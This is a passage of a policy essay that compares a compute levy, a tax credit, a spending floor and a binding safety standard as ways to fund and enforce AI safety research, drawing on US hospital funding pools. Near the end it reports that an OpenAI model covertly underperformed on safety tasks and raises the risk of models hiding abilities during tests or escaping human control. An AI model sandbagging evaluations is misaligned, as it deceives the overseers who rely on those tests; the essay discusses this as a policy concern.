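A levy on a percentage of each frontier lab's total compute bill would fit better. At 5 percent, the hypothetical large lab with a $35 billion bill would pay $1.75 billion a year. It could not lower its payment by describing an ordinary experiment as safety research, because the levy would apply to all its compute. It could still lower its payment by hiding some of that compute.

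#### What public funders spend now

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, already runs a small independent fund paid for by voluntary contributions. The fund, called the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, and 60 won grants after expert review. One grant went to economists from Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, a project that a lab would be unlikely to choose when deciding how to use its chips.

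The total is about $36 million, which the hypothetical large lab spends on safety compute in ten days. The fund also depends on voluntary donors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In February the institute said the next round would open in the summer. By August it had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

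Larger British sums go to security. A plan published in October lists £621 million for AI, including £415 million for four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory.

A levy would give a research fund steady income, but the fund might struggle to spend it well. The Alignment Project's average grant was about £450,000. At that size, the large lab's $1.75 billion would pay for almost 3,000 grants a year, far more than the few qualified reviewers could assess. A levy should therefore start at a low rate, or the fund should make a small number of large, long-term grants to research institutes.

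#### How hospital pools have worked

Several American states collect money from hospitals and use it to fund care for patients who can't pay. Florida's fund, which began in 1984, took 1.5 percent of each hospital's net operating revenue. Mitchell and Norton (1996), in *Provider Assessments, the Uninsured, and Uncompensated Care*, added up what hospitals paid and received until September 1991. Hospitals as a group received more than they paid, because the state also drew on general taxes and federal matching money.

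| Type of hospital | Paid into the fund | Received | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $110 million | $413 million | +$303 million |
| Nonprofit | $359 million | $654 million | +$295 million |
| For-profit | $271 million | $153 million | −$118 million |

For-profit hospitals, which treated relatively few uninsured patients, therefore helped to pay for care elsewhere. A levy on labs could likewise make a lab that neglects safety pay for research by others. But the fund didn't spread unpaid care more evenly among hospitals. The 16 hospitals that provided 46 percent of Florida's unpaid care in 1983 still provided 47 percent in 1991. Mitchell and Norton describe trends and don't isolate the fund's effect, so other changes in Florida may explain part of the pattern.

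Florida spent most of the money on insuring more people through Medicaid. Other states mainly paid lump sums to hospitals, which had no obligation to spend them on uninsured patients. New York's pool pays hospitals more than $1 billion a year, but a hospital's grant usually has no relation to the charity care it gives, according to *Invincible Indigence*, from the Empire Center, a think tank critical of state spending. In 2016 the formula in effect moved more than $100 million from hospitals with greater need to hospitals with less. A safety fund faces a similar risk, so it should pay for named projects and check the results. A general grant to a university or a lab could replace money the recipient would have spent anyway.

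Massachusetts has the opposite problem of too little money. Its fund collects $165 million a year from hospitals and insurers and has run a deficit in nearly every year since 2006, according to the Massachusetts Health & Hospital Association. By law, hospitals alone cover the gap. *Healthcare Fund That Covers Massachusetts Uninsured Facing $600M Deficit* (Kuznitz) reports that the shortfall was $300 million last year and could reach $600 million by fiscal 2028. A research fund can avoid deficits by awarding only what it has collected, but its levy would still need to be set as a percentage to keep pace with the labs' budgets.

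The organizations that pay a levy can also lobby to have it repealed. In 1992 Florida added a charge of $1.50 a day for each nursing home patient, and the industry's lobbying got it repealed within about two years. Five wealthy labs would have more money for lobbying than Florida's nursing homes did.

Labs might also cut their own safety work once they were paying for somebody else's. Moran found that nonprofit hospitals spent 9 percent less on charity care where publicly funded health centres were one standard deviation more common, and 35 percent less when their states expanded Medicaid. The hospitals kept the same assistance policies but spent less because fewer patients needed help. Safety research differs, because a grant to a university doesn't remove a lab's need to study its own models. But if the large lab stopped its $1.3 billion of safety research after paying the $1.75 billion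 levy, total spending would rise by only about $450 million, and all the money would go to people outside the company.

#### Research without the newest models

Most of those people could not use a frontier lab's unreleased models, which is the main weakness of a levy. The Alignment Project can give researchers cloud computing and credits for using finished models. The institute's staff have priority access to top models, but a grant cannot get an outsider the same access if the lab refuses.

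Outsiders can work freely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skills, two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, so independent researchers are getting strong models sooner. Still, seven months would be more than a third of the 18-month takeoff that Gan models. Studying another company's open-weight model also doesn't show outsiders how a lab trains its own.

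With a levy, the law would also need to require labs to give researchers access to their models. It could let a lab pay part of its levy in computing time on its own systems, as long as the fund that collects the levy chose the researchers and the projects. The lab would lose control over the research agenda, and researchers could study the models that matter most.

### A tax credit for safety research

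In *Catalytic Regulation*, an article in the magazine AI Frontiers, Arbel (2026) argues for a tax credit on the grounds that Washington is reluctant to pass mandates while it sees AI as a race with China. Arbel adds that a credit would not slow labs down or impose compliance costs, and that the research it produced would help later legislators write better rules.

Arbel models a safety tax credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of these drugs in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed which drugs they spent it on. Arbel expects a safety credit to work the same way when a research director decides which team gets the next cluster of chips.

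The comparison makes the credit look better than it should, for two reasons. The 1983 law also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for each drug, so the credit was only part of the reward. And regulators confirm that a drug works before anyone can sell it, but no agency can yet confirm that a piece of safety research has made AI safer.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (*Racing to Safety*, 2026) would add credits for customers who buy secure AI products. They would also recover tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work, which makes their plan more like a levy. Arbel suggests that businesses might get a 10 percent credit on tokens from certified systems. This would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to meet the American standard. But a customer credit would need a test of whether a model is safe.

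Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a simpler credit of 25 percent for qualifying research. A company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

Requiring an increase is sensible, because otherwise the large lab could collect $325 million for the $1.3 billion of safety compute it already uses. The size of the credit also depends on whether it covers only the increase or all safety spending. If the lab raised its spending from $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion, a credit on the extra $200 million would be worth $50 million, while a credit on the whole amount would be worth $375 million. A fast-growing lab could also qualify while safety's share of its compute fell. If the large lab's compute bill doubled to $70 billion and its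 safety compute rose to $1.4 billion, that share would fall from just under 4 percent to 2 percent.

A 25 percent credit may also be too small to get labs to use more of their chips for safety research. The credit returns about 38 cents on a chip-hour that costs $1.50. A lab that could sell the same hour for $4 would make $2.50, and it might value the hour even more for training its next model. The credit would do more to encourage spending on salaries and outside grants, where the lab gives up only money. A lab with no profit would have no tax to reduce, so the credit would be worth little to it at first unless Congress paid it in cash.

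#### Relabelling for money

A company can claim a research credit for ordinary work by describing it as research. Arbel accepts that auditors will struggle to separate safety work from capability work, but thinks cheating would be irrational because labs already have strong reasons to invest in capability. They would gain little from elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, and they would risk their reputations.

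But a lab could leave its research unchanged and call more of it safety. Relabelling $2 billion of experiments would earn it $500 million. ARI's list of eight qualifying areas makes relabelling easier, since it includes data privacy and protection against unauthorised access, which any company with customers has to work on. The publication requirement is a better safeguard, for the same reason as in the AI Futures Project's floor.

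What hospitals report can change when money depends on it. In 2018 Medicare began using hospitals' reported unpaid care to calculate some of their payments. *Hospital Responses to New Disproportionate Share Payment Rules*, by Markell, Anderson and Meiselbach, compares reports from before and after the change. Relative to independent nonprofits, for-profit chains increased their reported unpaid care by 49 percent, and their payments rose by 18 percent. The two largest for-profit chains accounted for most of this effect.

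Some of those hospitals may have treated more patients who couldn't pay, but the data can't distinguish that from a change in bookkeeping. A tax agency reviewing a lab's claim would have the same difficulty. The study concerns a payment for care, not a research credit, but it suggests that rewards for reported work most benefit the largest organisations, which have the best accountants, and every frontier lab would be among them.

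### A standard for the models themselves

Supporters of a safety standard care much more about whether a model is dangerous than about how much a lab spent to make it safe, so they think a lab that finds a cheap way to make its models safe should be free to use it. The news site Quartz reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which have to meet binding safety rules because they can kill many people.

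On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for legislation. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The imaginary young lab, which has only $100 million in revenue but a $3 billion research budget, would be covered if its models were large enough. Developers would test for four dangers:

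- help with biological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of human control;
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

Under a safety standard, frontier AI labs would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, use the lab's most capable models, and publish a review that the lab could redact only to protect confidential information. To stop labs from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators, which would amount to a small levy for that purpose.

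Anthropic wants fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue. A fine of 1 percent would be $400 million for a lab with $40 billion in revenue, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation under New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic also sets out options for letting an agency block new models or, in extreme cases, restrict existing ones.

The proposal regulates results less than its supporters suggest. An agency could act on four kinds of violation, three of them procedural: missing documents, an unsuitable evaluator, or too little time and access for the evaluation. The fourth requires the company or the evaluator to find that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one of Anthropic's suggested limits on the agency's power, officials could not act on their own judgement of the risk, so the standard's strictness would depend on the evaluator.

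#### The objection that nobody can judge safety yet

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues against relying on such judgements. Westover considers a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors disagree, the company must stop development until it has answered their objections.

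One objection is that the rule acts too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Thieves could also steal a lab's methods even if the lab never releases a dangerous model, and labs that only promise to stop later do little to persuade rivals to stop now. Anthropic's proposal partly answers these objections because it requires strong security and covers risks from models that a company uses internally. But its penalties restrict the use of models and would not stop a lab from training the next one.

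The second objection is harder to answer. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgement, under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and dangerous development would carry on with official approval. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist. OpenAI found that one of its models covertly did worse on safety tasks, which suggests that a model could also hide its abilities during a test.

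Westover prefers stopgaps that limit what labs can do and that auditors could check without knowing how dangerous any model is. Labs might, for example, have to use only models more than six months old for AI research, or cut the compute they spend on that research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. The same reasoning favours a spending floor over a safety standard for now, though a floor does much less to slow labs down. Westover also wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment, which a floor or a levy could fund.

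A safety standard that could block a model's release would give labs a stronger financial motive to comply than any fine. If a quarter of the $40 billion lab's revenue depended on a new model, each month of delay would cost it more than $800 million. But the lab would spend its money on passing the current tests and would have little reason to fund research into controlling models that nobody has built yet, which OpenAI's Superalignment team was set up to do.

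### Scoring the four instruments

The scores below are judgements. They assume Congress writes each law roughly as its supporters propose. The last row instead assumes a regulator as short of staff and clear rules as the IRS has been with hospitals. The levy does best in that row, because a lab's compute bill is easier to check than its research. It does worst on access, which a separate duty could improve.

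| Test | Spending floor | Levy and independent fund | Tax credit | Safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists relabelling | Poor: each relabelled job helps the lab comply | Good: the lab owes the same whatever its chips do, though applicants may oversell projects | Poor: relabelled work earns money | Fair: spending earns nothing, but the lab can train its models for the tests |
| Independent of the labs | Poor: the lab chooses the projects | Good: the fund chooses them | Poor: the lab chooses the projects | Fair: outsiders judge the models, but the lab directs the research |
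| Gives researchers access to frontier models | Good: the lab's own staff do the work | Poor: outsiders need the lab's permission | Good: the lab's own staff do most of the work | Fair: evaluators get access, but other researchers don't |
| Cheap to administer | Poor: auditors must classify the lab's computing jobs | Fair: collection is simple, but choosing projects takes many experts | Fair: the tax system exists, but officials must check research claims | Poor: skilled evaluators must examine every major model |
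| Works if enforcement is weak | Poor: labs report compliance and change little | Fair: most of the money still arrives, but some goes to weak projects | Poor: the public pays for work that labs would do anyway | Poor: dangerous models gain official approval |
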